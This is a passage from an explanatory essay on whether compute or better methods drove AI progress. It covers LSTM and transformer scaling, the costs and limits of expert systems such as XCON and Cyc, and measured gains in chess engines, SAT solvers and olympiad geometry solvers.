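If the two fitted curves are extended to smaller scales, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM shrinks until it disappears at roughly 10¹³ FLOP. Below that point, the curves put the LSTM slightly ahead. A 1990 workstation, at 10⁷ FLOP per second, would have taken about twelve days to do 10¹³ FLOP.

A researcher who ran the workstation for a year could have performed about 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. At that scale, the transformer's advantage is about threefold. On average, an LSTM would assign the right token a probability of about 1 in 460 and a transformer about 1 in 320, so neither could have written a sensible sentence. The largest Connection Machine could have used 25 times as much computation in a month, and at that scale the transformer's advantage would have been about sevenfold.

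These figures are extrapolated well below the smallest runs that Gundlach and colleagues used for their fits, so they are only order-of-magnitude estimates. But they suggest that someone who had invented the transformer in 1990 would have gained little from it, and might well have dropped it. Karpathy's work offers some support, since he also tried a tiny transformer about the size of LeCun's network and could not get it to read digits as well as the 1989 design.

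Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a general pattern in which many improvements help little, or even hurt, in small training runs and become more valuable as compute grows. Researchers on small machines therefore have trouble recognising their own good ideas. This undercuts the choice between ideas and computing power that McCarthy and Moravec disagreed about. McCarthy was right that a better idea was missing, at least for language, but it would have helped very little on a machine of that period.

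The same pattern changes how much of the progress since then can be credited to better methods. An earlier estimate held that better methods improved language models between 2012 and 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. At small scales, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of less than a hundredfold. Most of the 3,360-fold gain they estimate for 2023 comes from the move to transformers, which helps only in large training runs. A smaller part comes from Hoffmann's correction to Kaplan's rule.

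Some improvements don't follow this pattern. Shifting images and using dropout would have helped LeCun in 1989, because his network had few examples and tended to memorise them. The inference from LSTMs and transformers applies to choosing an architecture when there is plenty of text.

### Older designs with billions of weights

The comparison between LSTMs and transformers is based on the amount of arithmetic, which doesn't capture how slow an LSTM is. An LSTM's state after each token depends on its state after the previous one, so a computer has to work through a passage of 2,048 tokens in 2,048 successive steps, and adding processors doesn't reduce the number of steps. A transformer can process the whole passage at once during training, which suits graphics processors far better.

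Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *ParaRNN*, found a way around this at Apple. Their program

1. guesses the network's state after every token in the passage at once,
2. checks how far each guess is from what the previous state implies,
3. corrects all the guesses together by Newton's method, which replaces a curved equation with a straight-line approximation and solves that, and
4. repeats the check and the correction until the states agree.

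Three rounds were enough for the networks the group tried. Each round takes a number of parallel steps that grows only with the logarithm of the passage's length, so 2,048 tokens need about 11 steps. Training ran up to 665 times as fast as with the simple step-by-step method. The group then trained an LSTM and a related design with 7 billion weights each, and both predicted text about as well as transformers of similar size.

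Danieli and colleagues had to simplify the feedback connections inside these networks, so they were not exact copies of the old ones. Otherwise the corrections would have needed far too much memory and arithmetic. Even so, the result suggests that LSTMs fell behind partly because they could not use the machines that became cheap. Total computing power therefore doesn't fully measure what a design lacks, as Moravec had found when he tried to fit his mapping program onto a Connection Machine.

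A more thorough redesign does better still. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared transformers with xLSTM, a descendant of the LSTM that can calculate its memory updates in parallel. Over 672 training runs, with models of 80 million to 7 billion weights, xLSTM reached a lower loss for the same compute. Hochreiter, one of the LSTM's inventors, is among the authors, and several of them work at NXAI, which publishes xLSTM's software.

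This seems to contradict the results of Gundlach and colleagues, but they deliberately left xLSTM out and used the older design. Passage length probably matters too. The computation a transformer needs to compare tokens grows with the square of the passage's length, while the computation for xLSTM's memory grows in proportion to it. Beck and colleagues mostly used passages of 8,192 tokens, 64 times as long as those in the smaller experiments. They suggest that xLSTM leads because the arithmetic it saves can go into a larger network. Their comparison covers only prediction loss, and only transformers that use all their weights for every token.

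Carrying a memory from one token to the next was therefore a sound idea, and networks that do it can still compete after thirty years. But researchers had to change how the 1997 network's memory works so that they could train the competitive versions on large parallel machines, and the experiments can't separate the effect of those changes from the effect of the machines.

### The faster fall in loss since early 2026

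A scaling law describes one design trained on one kind of data. Companies keep changing both, so their results need not follow the law's curve. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most AI methods only harness abilities that come from training a predictor on a very large body of data. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) therefore proposed loss as a common measure of progress and published OpenAI's own record.

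*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, which evaluates AI systems, covers 13 models since GPT-3.5. All were measured on the same sample of OpenAI's code, which the company had kept out of training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, or seven times as fast.

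A standard scaling law would suggest a slowdown instead. If compute grows by the same factor every year, the reducible part of the loss shrinks by the same percentage each year, so each year's fall is smaller than the last. If compute alone had produced the old rate by growing 4.1 times a year, it would have had to grow at least 20,000 times a year to produce the new one. OpenAI can't have bought that much hardware, so better methods, better data or both must account for much of the change.

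Some of them may date from before 2026. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), LessWrong user gw argues that OpenAI failed for about two years to scale up this stage of training, then solved the problem around March 2026. On this account, OpenAI then applied two years of accumulated research at once and moved quickly to larger runs with computing power it already had. gw offers this as the default explanation, not as an established fact. If it is right, the average over the whole period is a better guide to the underlying pace than either the old rate or the new one. With nine months at the new rate, that average is about 0.047 a year, roughly twice the old rate.

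Anthropic released its own record in December. In it, Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now the company's chief science officer, shows that loss also falls over time. He points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that this measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. The loss curves therefore track how well networks learn from text, but miss some of the abilities that models now gain from compute.

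## What happened when rule-based systems got faster machines and more rules?

The evidence on rule-based systems comes from a few large projects that gave them faster machines or much more knowledge. Nobody has rebuilt MYCIN or R1 and rerun it with far more rules, as Karpathy rebuilt LeCun's network and gave it more data. Most of the large projects disappointed, for one or more of three likely reasons. The programs may still have had too few facts, they may have drawn conclusions too slowly, or much of what people know may not fit into rules. Entering more facts would fix the first problem and faster machines might fix the second, but neither would help much with knowledge that nobody can write down as rules.

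### Machines built for symbolic programs

Symbolics, Lisp Machine Incorporated and Texas Instruments sold Lisp machines in the 1980s. Senator writes that these workstations were optimised for the processing expert systems do and often came with sophisticated programming tools. The machines lost out to general-purpose workstations from Sun and Apollo, which had far more customers.

Lenat's Eurisko was one of the better demonstrations of what a Lisp machine could do. According to *Cyc*, Yuxi Liu's 2025 history of Lenat's work, Eurisko spent about 1,300 hours of processor time on a Xerox Lisp machine, much of it designing fleets for a war game, and won the 1981 tournament. But the computing time was useful because Lenat kept correcting the program. He checked the results every morning, deleted bad rules and added better ones, and claimed 60% of the credit for the win.

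Expert systems outlasted the Lisp machines. Shells moved to ordinary computers, and Oracle and other companies added rule processing to their databases.

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry made a more ambitious attempt with the Fifth Generation project, which ran from 1982 to 1992. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the investment at ¥54.15 billion (about $417 million) and the staff at around 100 young engineers. They built parallel computers to run logic programs, which consist of facts and rules. These programs typically answer questions by backward chaining, as MYCIN did. Each step in the chain is one logical inference, and the project aimed for 100 million inferences a second.

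It reached that target, according to *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (Bibel, 1992). Wolfgang Bibel, a German specialist in automated reasoning, had followed the project from the start and admitted that he shared its vision. He reported that some programs sped up almost in proportion to the number of processors. The engineers used the machines to run a database manager, a language for representing knowledge, a theorem prover, and an operating system with about 133,000 lines of code in their own logic language. Bibel called all this an outstanding scientific success. He also wrote that the economic impact was "probably close to zero", though he thought it was far too early to judge basic research that way.

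Shapiro (1992), another invited reviewer, noted that most speakers at the evaluation workshop expected the hardware to matter less in the long run than the software. Some called the spending on hardware a mistake. They agreed that the software had reached few people because it ran only on the project's own machines.

Even at a hundred million inferences a second, a search without knowledge to guide it does not get far. With three choices at each step, it can try every sequence up to about 16 steps long in a second, and up to about 26 steps in a day. The project was never meant to supply such knowledge on a large scale. Bibel says its first report included a vision of knowledge engineering for political reasons, and the public mistook this for the final goal. The project showed that engineers could make inference fast, but it did little to test what a program with a great deal of knowledge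 could do with that speed.

### The hardware lottery

Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that research ideas often win because they suit the available hardware and software, not because they are better. This raises the possibility that symbolic AI lost simply because the wrong chips became cheap. Her main example is neural networks, which waited a long time for suitable hardware. Ordinary processors handle complicated instructions well, but all their data has to pass through one narrow channel to memory. Neural networks mostly multiply large tables of numbers, which quickly fills that channel. In 2012, Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another group solved the same task with two cores and four graphics processors.

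For the 1980s, however, this argument counts against symbolic AI. Hooker treats symbolic AI as the winner of that period's hardware lottery, because the field's main languages, Lisp and Prolog, suited logical expressions and made neural networks awkward to program. She adds that most of the special machines of the time, including Japan's and the Connection Machine, were designed for logic programming. She overstates this for the Connection Machine, which ran backpropagation very efficiently. But rule-based programs had languages and machines made for them, and they also ran well on ordinary processors, which by Hooker's account became about a thousand times faster between 1980 and 2010. Expert systems fell out of favour while the hardware they ran on was improving.

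Hooker concedes that it is hard to know how an idea would have performed on different hardware, but symbolic AI is one of the few cases where someone funded an attempt to find out.

The argument is more convincing for the period since 2012. A new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two or three years to develop, so manufacturers design for methods that already have a market. Hooker describes the capsule network, an unusual kind of neural network that runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on graphics processors. A symbolic method that needed its own chip would have the same trouble today. The lack of suitable chips could delay a revival of symbolic methods, but it can't explain their original decline.

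### A hundred thousand rules without a slowdown

A rule-based program must check at every step which of its rules apply, and this takes longer when there are more rules. By 1990, several groups had found that programs that learned new rules could become slower overall, which researchers called the utility problem. In a doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon, *Production Matching for Large Learning Systems*, Doorenbos (1995) set out to remove this problem by improving the procedure for finding which rules apply.

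The best existing procedure was called Rete. It works roughly like this:

1. Rete keeps a running record of which facts satisfy which conditions, so it doesn't have to check every rule from scratch at each step.
2. For a rule with several conditions, it has a series of junctions. Each junction combines facts that satisfy the conditions so far with facts that satisfy the next one.
3. When a fact changes, Rete passes the change to every junction that uses it.

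With 100,000 rules, one change can reach a huge number of junctions. Most of them have nothing on the other side to combine it with, so the work is wasted. Doorenbos's version, Rete/UL, disconnects a junction from one side while the other side is empty. It never disconnects both sides at once, because new data could then no longer reach the junction.

Doorenbos tested a new matching procedure on a varied set of programs that each learned at least 100,000 rules. One learned 113,938, which *Matching 100,000 Learned Rules* describes as the most in any rule-based system at the time. Under the old procedure, matching time rose in proportion to the number of rules. Doorenbos (1994) found in *Combining Left and Right Unlinking for Matching a Large Number of Learned Rules* that, with the new procedure, five of seven programs passed 100,000 rules with no significant increase in matching time.

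That is more than 130 times as many rules as R1 had in 1979, and the improvement came from a better algorithm that needed no special machine. Slow inference was therefore a solvable problem for plain if-then rules.

Doorenbos, Tambe and Newell (1992) asked whether learned rules would stay effective as their number grew, after one program added 10,112 rules to its original 1,819. The program was built on Soar, a system that stores the solution to a small problem as a new rule so that it doesn't have to solve the problem again. Such rules mostly save time on conclusions the program could already reach. A hundred thousand of them can make a scheduler faster without adding any knowledge of the world beyond what its original rules and inputs contained.

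### What it cost to keep XCON up to date

Rules that people write about the world can become wrong when the world changes. DEC kept releasing new computers and parts, and each one could make some of XCON's rules wrong. In 1987, Elliot Soloway, Judy Bachant and Keith Jensen reported that XCON had grown to about 6,200 rules, that roughly half of them changed every year, and that the program was becoming harder to modify.

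A little arithmetic shows why this matters. Suppose a team can write or revise *r* rules a year, and a fraction *f* of the rules goes out of date each year. A knowledge base of *N* rules then needs *f* × *N* revisions a year, and it stops growing when revisions take up all the team's time:

*N* = *r* / *f*

R1 gained about 100 rules a month in 1979, or 1,200 a year. At that pace, with half the rules changing every year, one team could maintain at most 2,400 rules. Keeping 6,200 rules current would take 3,100 revisions a year, the full output of more than two and a half such teams, without adding any new rules. This assumes that revising a rule takes no longer than writing one, but it probably does take longer if the rules interact.

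DEC could afford to maintain XCON because the system saved it so much money, but many other companies had less to gain. Faster computers don't reduce the cost of maintenance, and adding rules increases it.

Common knowledge, such as the fact that a horse has one head, goes out of date much more slowly than a parts catalogue. This gave Cyc an advantage over XCON and partly explains why Lenat's team could build a knowledge base thousands of times as large.

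### Thirty million assertions

Liu collected every published figure on Cyc's size and cost, and estimated that it had taken about 2,000 person-years and about $200 million to write about 30 million assertions, each a fact or rule in Cyc's logical language. On average, one person added 15,000 assertions a year, at a little under $7 each. The total cost is well below the $500 million implied by Lenat's 1987 budget, because a person-year cost about $100,000 instead of $250,000.

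At the same rates, an increase of the size that neural networks have had many times over looks like this:

| | Cyc | A thousand times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Assertions | 30 million | 30 billion |
| Work | 2,000 person-years | 2 million person-years |
| Cost | $200 million | $200 billion |

The cost is no longer unthinkable. Senator cites an estimate that companies invested more than $252 billion in AI in 2024. Labour is a bigger obstacle. A team of 50, about the size of Cyc's, would need 40,000 years, and hiring more people might not help. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) reports that when Cycorp, the company behind Cyc, experimented with larger teams, total output generally fell because the work became less coherent and passed through more layers of management.

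Assertions also didn't get cheaper as quickly as computing did. By Liu's figures, each assertion cost about $5 between 1990 and 2010 and about $0.70 after 2015. If the price of computing halves every eighteen months, it falls by the same proportion in just over four years. Liu also suspects that many of the later assertions were easier to write because they recorded business rules that a client already had on paper.

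The average covers a lot of variation of this kind. Around 1990, Lenat's team estimated that each rule took 80 minutes, including testing, or about 1,500 rules a year for someone working 2,000 hours. Later, an intelligence analyst with a little training could enter up to 100 assertions an hour about terrorist groups. Stating that a group was founded in 1990 takes much less work than writing a rule about what makes people happy, but each counts as one assertion.

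### How Cyc draws a conclusion

Lenat and Marcus give the example of a person watching their daughter take her first step. Is the person smiling? Cyc can work this out from general statements such as these:

- A person's daughter is one of their children.
- People love their children.
- Taking one's first step is a significant accomplishment.
- When someone you love accomplishes something significant, you are happy to learn of it.
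- People smile when something makes them happy.

Cyc begins by assuming the opposite, that the person is not smiling. It then combines statements two at a time. The first two give "people love their daughters", and combining that with the situation gives "this person loves this girl". After about half a dozen more steps, Cyc reaches a contradiction, so the assumption must be false. The steps also serve as the explanation.

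None of these statements is always true, so Cyc treats them as true by default. It gathers arguments for and against a conclusion and generally gives priority to the more specific one. It also divides its knowledge into contexts, so Jedi can exist in the *Star Wars* context without contradicting the real-world context, where there are none. These contexts were meant to solve the problem that had kept separate expert systems from being combined.

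A program needs a very expressive logic to distinguish "every Swede has a king" (the same king) from "every Swede has a mother" (different mothers), or to represent what one person thinks another person wants. No one has found a fast general method of drawing conclusions in such a logic. Wolfram recalls that Lenat at first saw the search for correct inferences as the main problem.

Lenat's team added specialized reasoners to Cyc because its general theorem prover was too slow. To answer whether Austin is in the Milky Way, a general theorem prover has to follow a long chain of locations. One of Cyc's specialized reasoners works out all such chains in advance and looks up the answer. Others solve quadratic equations or balance chemical equations. Cyc had 20 of these reasoners in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. The team kept the general theorem prover as a last resort until Lenat noticed that,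 over decades, more than a million queries in a row had reached it and run out of time. They switched it off in about 2013, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran slightly faster.

This is the clearest result on whether faster machines would have made symbolic reasoning practical in its most general form. Processors improved enormously over those decades, and the general prover still didn't finish. Cyc's knowledge base also grew, which made the prover's task harder, but a project like Cyc has little use for a method that works only with a small knowledge base.

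Building the shortcuts required help from human experts. When Cyc was too slow at a new task, the team showed its reasoning to an expert and asked how people avoid such a long route. The team often turned the answer into a new reasoner. Feigenbaum's group had questioned Djerassi in much the same way to get rules for DENDRAL. The knowledge acquisition bottleneck now affected the inference engine as well as the knowledge base, although in the classic design the engine was supposed to stay the same while the knowledge grew.

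### What Cyc did, and what it was supposed to do

Cyc has had paying customers for decades. At the Cleveland Clinic, it helped researchers find patients for clinical studies by turning a doctor's question into a database query and showing its reasoning. It also looked for causal chains that might explain why a particular mutation is associated with a particular disease. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a financial application that flagged a possible case of insider dealing because an organisational chart showed that two people had once sat next to each other. Liu estimates that American military and intelligence agencies provided about half of Cycorp's income before 2010. One of their projects was a database of terrorist groups and attacks.

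Liu judges that all the known applications of Cyc use standard methods of expert systems, data integration and information retrieval, which IBM or Oracle could also have supplied. At a meeting of expert-systems pioneers in 2018, a Cycorp speaker described the company in similar terms, as "the last surviving large expert system company".

Cyc's developers had planned something much bigger. In 1987, Lenat forecast that reading would replace typing as the main way of adding knowledge to Cyc after about a decade. Around 1990, he and his colleagues expected that by 2000 nobody would think of having a computer without Cyc on it. In 2001, when Cyc had 1.5 million assertions, he predicted that internet volunteers would bring it to 100 million by 2007, about as much as a typical person knows. It had about 25 million in 2021. In 2016, he spoke to MIT Technology Review of "the doneness of Cyc" and said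 that most of what remained to be added was specialist knowledge.

By the original plan, Cyc's knowledge base is large enough. Lenat and Feigenbaum had asked for just under a million frames, with one concept in each. Around 1990, Cyc had about 20 assertions for every concept, so a million frames would correspond to roughly 20 million assertions. Cyc has passed that number, with ten times the labour they budgeted for, and it still does not learn by reading on its own. The conversion is rough, and Lenat later raised his estimate of how much was needed. But if the required amount goes up each time the project reaches it, the claim that Cyc has too little knowledge can't be tested.

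The obstacle was reading English. By about 2000, Cyc's language could be translated into stilted English, but translating English into Cyc's language did not work. In 2006, Cycorp's best system got about half its sentences right, and in 2023 people still checked every assertion by hand. Lenat and Marcus hoped that language models would do the translating. They tried GPT-3 on a question about whether someone had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain day, but the formula it produced wrongly had the date touching the object.

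### The missing tests

Cycorp has never published evidence that would settle how well Cyc works. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, who both favour symbolic methods, wrote in 2015 that no systematic evaluation of Cyc's contents, abilities and limits had appeared. Several organisations had evaluated it but kept the results private. Cycorp released part of the knowledge base as OpenCyc in 2001 but withdrew it in 2017, and a fuller version for researchers became unavailable about two years later. Liu found no results for Cyc on public benchmarks.

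Cycorp could easily have run the most useful test, which would have been to ask Cyc the same questions with one million, ten million and thirty million assertions, using the same reasoners each time. The results would have shown whether more knowledge produced steady gains, as more text does for language models, or whether the gains had stopped. Outsiders know what Cyc cost, but without those results they can't tell how much the last ten million assertions improved it.

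This limits the case both for and against Cyc. Liu argues from the absence of public results, but a private company that sells expert systems has ordinary reasons to disclose little. Still, Lenat spent forty years trying to persuade a sceptical field, and a strong public result would have been the best way to do so. His failure to present one is moderate evidence that he had none.

Cyc's defenders view its record more favorably. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* reports that Cyc can produce arguments a hundred steps long in seconds. Lenat and Marcus contrast this with ChatGPT, which in early 2023 told them that Romeo commits suicide and then that there was no way to know whether he dies in the play. The example is weaker now that later models have replaced that one. They also point out that recording separately that moose are not mice, and so on for the 10,000 most common kinds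 of living thing, would take on the order of a hundred million statements. Cyc instead uses the biological classification of species and one rule, that two groups don't overlap unless one contains the other. On this view, Cyc's 30 million assertions capture far more than 30 million facts.

*Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025), which also favours symbolic reasoning, suggests that Cyc had little influence on other research because it was a closed system. This is plausible because hardly anyone outside the company could build on Cyc. ImageNet, by contrast, was open to anyone entering the contest.

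Even so, Lenat and Marcus concede that Cyc's knowledge is often not deep or broad enough, its command of English is often not good enough, and it is often too slow.

### Billions of simple facts

Other projects collected facts with less work by settling for simpler ones. A knowledge graph stores statements in three parts, such as "Canberra – capital of – Australia". Cyc used a similar format at first, until Lenat's team decided that it could not express enough.

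The thousandfold increase in the number of facts has already happened. Google reported that its Knowledge Graph held 3.5 billion facts about 500 million things when it launched in 2012. By 2020 Google reported 500 billion facts, more than 16,000 times Cyc's 30 million assertions. Volunteers, with help from their own programs, have built Wikidata, a free counterpart with more than 100 million entries.

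These collections serve their purpose very well. They let a search engine directly answer a question about a person's age or a building's height, and help it tell apart people with the same name. They also work well as a source for other programs. The Cleveland Clinic's system held 120 million three-part statements about patients and treatments, and used Cyc mainly to interpret the questions.

Making knowledge graphs larger did not give them common sense, however. Most entries in a knowledge graph describe particular people, places and things. Adding a billion more would not supply the knowledge that a parent smiles at a child's first step, or that small parts might fall through a hole in a milling machine. Lenat and Marcus call the restricted languages behind such systems "baby-talk", because these languages leave out variables, "every" and "some", and statements about what people believe.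 Those restrictions make the systems fast. Knowledge graphs are therefore not a fair test of Lenat's theory, since they increased the number of facts by limiting what each fact could express.

NELL, the Never-Ending Language Learner, came closer to Lenat's second stage. Tom Mitchell's group at Carnegie Mellon started it in January 2010 with a few hundred categories and relations and a handful of examples of each. It searched web pages for phrases that tended to appear around the examples, used those phrases to find new examples, and repeated the process. After 67 days it had collected 242,000 beliefs, and the group estimated that 74% were correct. But accuracy fell from about 90% in the first third of the run to 57% in the last, as mistakes led to more mistakes. For example, NELL classified internet cookies as baked goods, and then added other computer files to the category because people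 delete those too. It went on to gather many millions of candidate beliefs, with people occasionally correcting it.

Lenat and Feigenbaum had predicted that a program would learn faster the more it already contained. In NELL's first months, what it had already learned also made it less accurate. They could reply that NELL started without enough knowledge to detect its own errors, and that Cyc was meant to provide such knowledge.

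### Missing facts or a bad fit?

Slow inference is the easiest of the three explanations to assess. It did not hold back programs like R1, and Doorenbos solved the problem for much larger collections of simple rules. Slow inference was an obstacle for programs that reason in an expressive logic, but faster hardware did not remove it.

It is much harder to tell a lack of facts from knowledge that does not fit into rules, because almost any mistake can be described either way. Liu retells an early case in which Cyc concluded that a bronze statue would still be a statue after someone melted it. Cyc had a rule that bronze stays bronze when it melts, and nobody had entered that a statue has to keep its shape. A reader commenting on Tsai's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) recalls another case from an early 1990s documentary. Cyc contained statements that people have no electrical parts and that a shaver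 in someone's hand is in a sense part of them, so it asked whether a man was still a person while shaving.

Adding one more assertion would fix each of these gaps, so Lenat considered them ordinary. A critic could answer that the gaps never end, because what people know about statues and shavers is not a list of statements, and each new rule needs exceptions that people discover only when something goes wrong.

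The two views predict different amounts of work for each new field. If Cyc only lacked facts, each new application should need fewer additions than the last. The Cleveland project gives this some support, since Lenat said in 2019 that 95% of the assertions Cyc used to answer the clinic's questions were already there. But the project also needed 120,000 new assertions, which would take eight person-years at Cyc's average rate, while PUFF had needed only 55 rules for its much narrower task. The terrorism database had taken more than 200,000 assertions a few years earlier. Two projects on such different subjects are too few to show a trend, and Cycorp has not published comparable figures for its other projects.

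## Does search over symbols improve with computing power?

Some symbolic programs have gained a great deal from better hardware, although decades of faster processors never made Cyc's general theorem prover useful. Researchers have measured the gains in systems that play chess, solve logical constraints, solve olympiad geometry problems and write short programs.

### What a thousandfold increase adds

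Suppose a search has *b* choices at each step and looks *d* steps ahead. It visits about *b*^*d* positions, so with 1,000 times the compute it can look further ahead by

log 1000 / log *b*

steps. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position. Programs avoid following them all with alpha-beta pruning: once one reply shows that a move is worse than an alternative, the program ignores the other replies to that move. At best, this cuts the effective number of choices to the square root of 35, or about 6.

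| Search | Effective choices per step | Added by 1,000 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, every legal move | 35 | 2 moves |
| Chess, ideal alpha-beta pruning | 6 | 4 moves |
| Logic, every combination of true and false | 2 | 10 variables |
| Logic, best proven method in August 2026 | 1.307 | 26 variables |

The table counts each player's turn as one move. The last row is for 3-SAT, a standard problem in which each constraint involves at most three true-or-false variables. The figure of 1.307 comes from *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, a page that tracks the record.

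Lowering *b* helps more than adding speed does, as Lenat and Feigenbaum argued. A search method that cuts *b* from 35 choices to 6 doubles the depth that a machine of any speed can reach, and it also doubles the depth gained from the next thousandfold increase in speed.

The formula gives only the extra depth. How much that depth helps depends on the task, and people have had to measure this by experiment.

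### Chess on a 1994 personal computer

IBM's Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 with 30 processors and 480 chips made for chess. Two decades later, an experimenter tested how much of that hardware a better program, Stockfish 8, would have needed. Stockfish 8, which still judged positions by rules that people had written, played thousands of games against slowed-down copies of itself and older programs with known ratings.

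Stockfish 8 reached Kasparov's rating of 2850 at about the speed of a 100 MHz Intel 486, a personal computer processor released in 1994. Deep Blue could examine about 200 million positions a second. Stockfish on a 486 would examine only one to three thousand, but it is much better at selecting which lines of play to follow.

More compute helped too. On a 2019 desktop computer, which was about 1,500 times as fast as the 486, the same program had a rating of about 3400, an average gain of roughly 170 points for each tenfold increase in speed. In the rating system that chess players use, a player with a 170-point lead should take about 73% of the points in a match. Chess programs thus improve with compute over a wide range, as neural networks do, but each further gain of the same size takes ten times as much compute as the last.

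The experimenter simulated a 486 by limiting the number of positions searched, and gave the program far more memory than such machines had, which probably made the old hardware look slightly better than it was. Stockfish's advantage over older programs also shrank at the slowest speeds, much as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM does.

The result is weaker support than it first appears for McCarthy's claim that the winning program of 1997 used computation in place of understanding, because Stockfish's developers did not find their improvements by thought alone. Since 2013, they have tested proposed changes by having volunteers' computers play enormous numbers of games. A 1994 computer could have run the finished program, but nobody in 1994 had the computing power to develop it that way.

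The same experimenter later reversed the test in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*. The 2013 version of Stockfish needed 32 times as much compute to play as well as the 2021 version. Over those eight years, a good desktop processor became about eight times as fast. Giving the old version that speedup closed 30% to 50% of the gap, depending on which ratings are used, so better programming contributed at least as much as hardware.

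These games lasted 30 seconds or less, and the figure might differ for slower games. Some of the 32-fold gain also came from learning rather than symbolic search, because Stockfish adopted a small neural network to judge positions in 2020.

### Old and new SAT solvers

A SAT solver decides whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a given set of constraints. In the early 1990s, the leading method was one from the early 1960s called DPLL, after its four inventors:

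1. Guess a value for one variable.
2. Work out which other values the constraints now force.
3. If they force a contradiction, go back to the latest guess and try the opposite value.

In the late 1990s, researchers extended DPLL with conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), which learns new constraints from contradictions. Suppose a solver guesses that P is true, then guesses values for 20 unrelated variables, and then guesses that R is true. Two of the constraints clash whenever P and R are both true. DPLL changes its guess about R, but it may repeat the clash for every combination of the 20 unrelated variables, up to about a million times. A CDCL solver works out that the clash depends only on P and R and adds the constraint "P and R are not both true", which rules out that combination for the rest of the search.

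Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) compared the effects of better programs and faster machines in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*. They ran three old solvers and three new ones on the same 200 problems, allowing up to 15 minutes per problem, on a computer from 1999 and another from 2019.

| Solver | Year | Solved on 1999 computer | Solved on 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 1996 | 73 | 76 |
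| zChaff | 2001 | 48 | 71 |
| siege | 2003 | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose | 2016 | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL | 2019 | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 | 2019 | 77 | 195 |

On average, new solvers on the old computer solved 94 problems, slightly more than the 80 solved by old solvers on the new computer. Fichte and colleagues conclude that progress in algorithms has mattered at least as much as progress in hardware.

The averages also show how much the gains from better hardware and better solvers depend on each other. Twenty years of hardware progress let an old solver handle 27 more problems on average, and a new solver 97 more. The solver Grasp gained only three. Most of the problems it failed to solve in 1999 must have been far too hard for it, or else something other than processor speed limited it.

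All six of these solvers learn from contradictions. To compare them with older methods, the team ran solvers by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who had written one for each method in a uniform style and without hardware tricks. Knuth's DPLL solver solved six problems on the old computer and four on the new one. His CDCL solver went from 31 to 98. With an added program that simplifies the constraints beforehand, the DPLL solver went from 4 to 45.

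Twenty years of hardware improvements did not help the leading method of the early 1990s when it was run unchanged, but they tripled the score of a method introduced a few years later. In this field, a lack of computing power limited only the symbolic programs that were already built on the right ideas.

The choice of problems probably favours the new solvers, because the problems come from competitions held around 2009 and 2012 and developers have often used this set to tune their programs. The new solvers solved nearly all 200 problems on the new computer, which leaves little room to measure any further gain.

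### Geometry with and without a neural network

Olympiad geometry allows symbolic search and neural networks to be compared on the same problems. The usual test is 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school mathematicians. An average gold medallist would solve about 26 of them.

Each program contains a symbolic deduction engine that uses forward chaining, applying rules of geometry to the facts in the problem until nothing new follows. The engine also turns facts about angles and lengths into equations and solves them.

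Speeding up such an engine achieves little by itself. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) describes a rewritten engine for this Google DeepMind system that finishes in about 3 seconds instead of 20 minutes. On a larger set of 50 olympiad problems, the old engine alone solved 14 and the new one 16. The old engine already reached every conclusion its rules allowed, so extra speed could not produce more.

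It lacks auxiliary points, which are points that are needed for the proof but not given in the problem. To prove that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles, for example, a student can mark the midpoint of the third side and join it to the opposite corner. This makes two triangles with matching sides, and the equal angles follow. Only a few of the endless points one could add are helpful.

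The first AlphaGeometry, from 2024, used a neural network to propose these points. DeepMind trained the network on 100 million artificial problems, and with its help the engine solved 25 of the 30 problems, up from 14. The improvement suggested that choosing good points took something like learned intuition.

Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, removed the neural network. They wrote an engine about 20 times as fast as AlphaGeometry's and ran it repeatedly with different extra points on a 64-core computer, without a graphics processor. Points chosen at random were enough to solve 25 problems.

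The full system, HAGeo, solved 28 problems. It calculates the figure's coordinates and looks for points with an unusual property, such as a midpoint that lies on a circle already in the figure, or a point where three lines meet. It picks among these at random, adds up to six rounds of points, and runs the engine. If that fails, it starts again with a new selection, up to 4,096 times.

| System | Where the extra points come from | Solved out of 30 |
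|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry's engine alone | None | 14 |
| Euclidea, the engine of Euclid-Omni | None | 16 |
| Wu's method with AlphaGeometry's engine | None | 21 |
| Euclid-Omni | Language model, 100,000 training problems | 22 |
| AlphaGeometry | Language model, 100 million training problems | 25 |
| Random points with HAGeo's engine | Chance | 25 |
| HAGeo | Hand-written heuristics and chance | 28 |
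| AlphaGeometry2 | Several stronger language models | 30 |

Duan and colleagues credit AlphaGeometry with 24 solved problems instead of 25 because they found that one of its published proofs assumes without justification that three points lie on a line.

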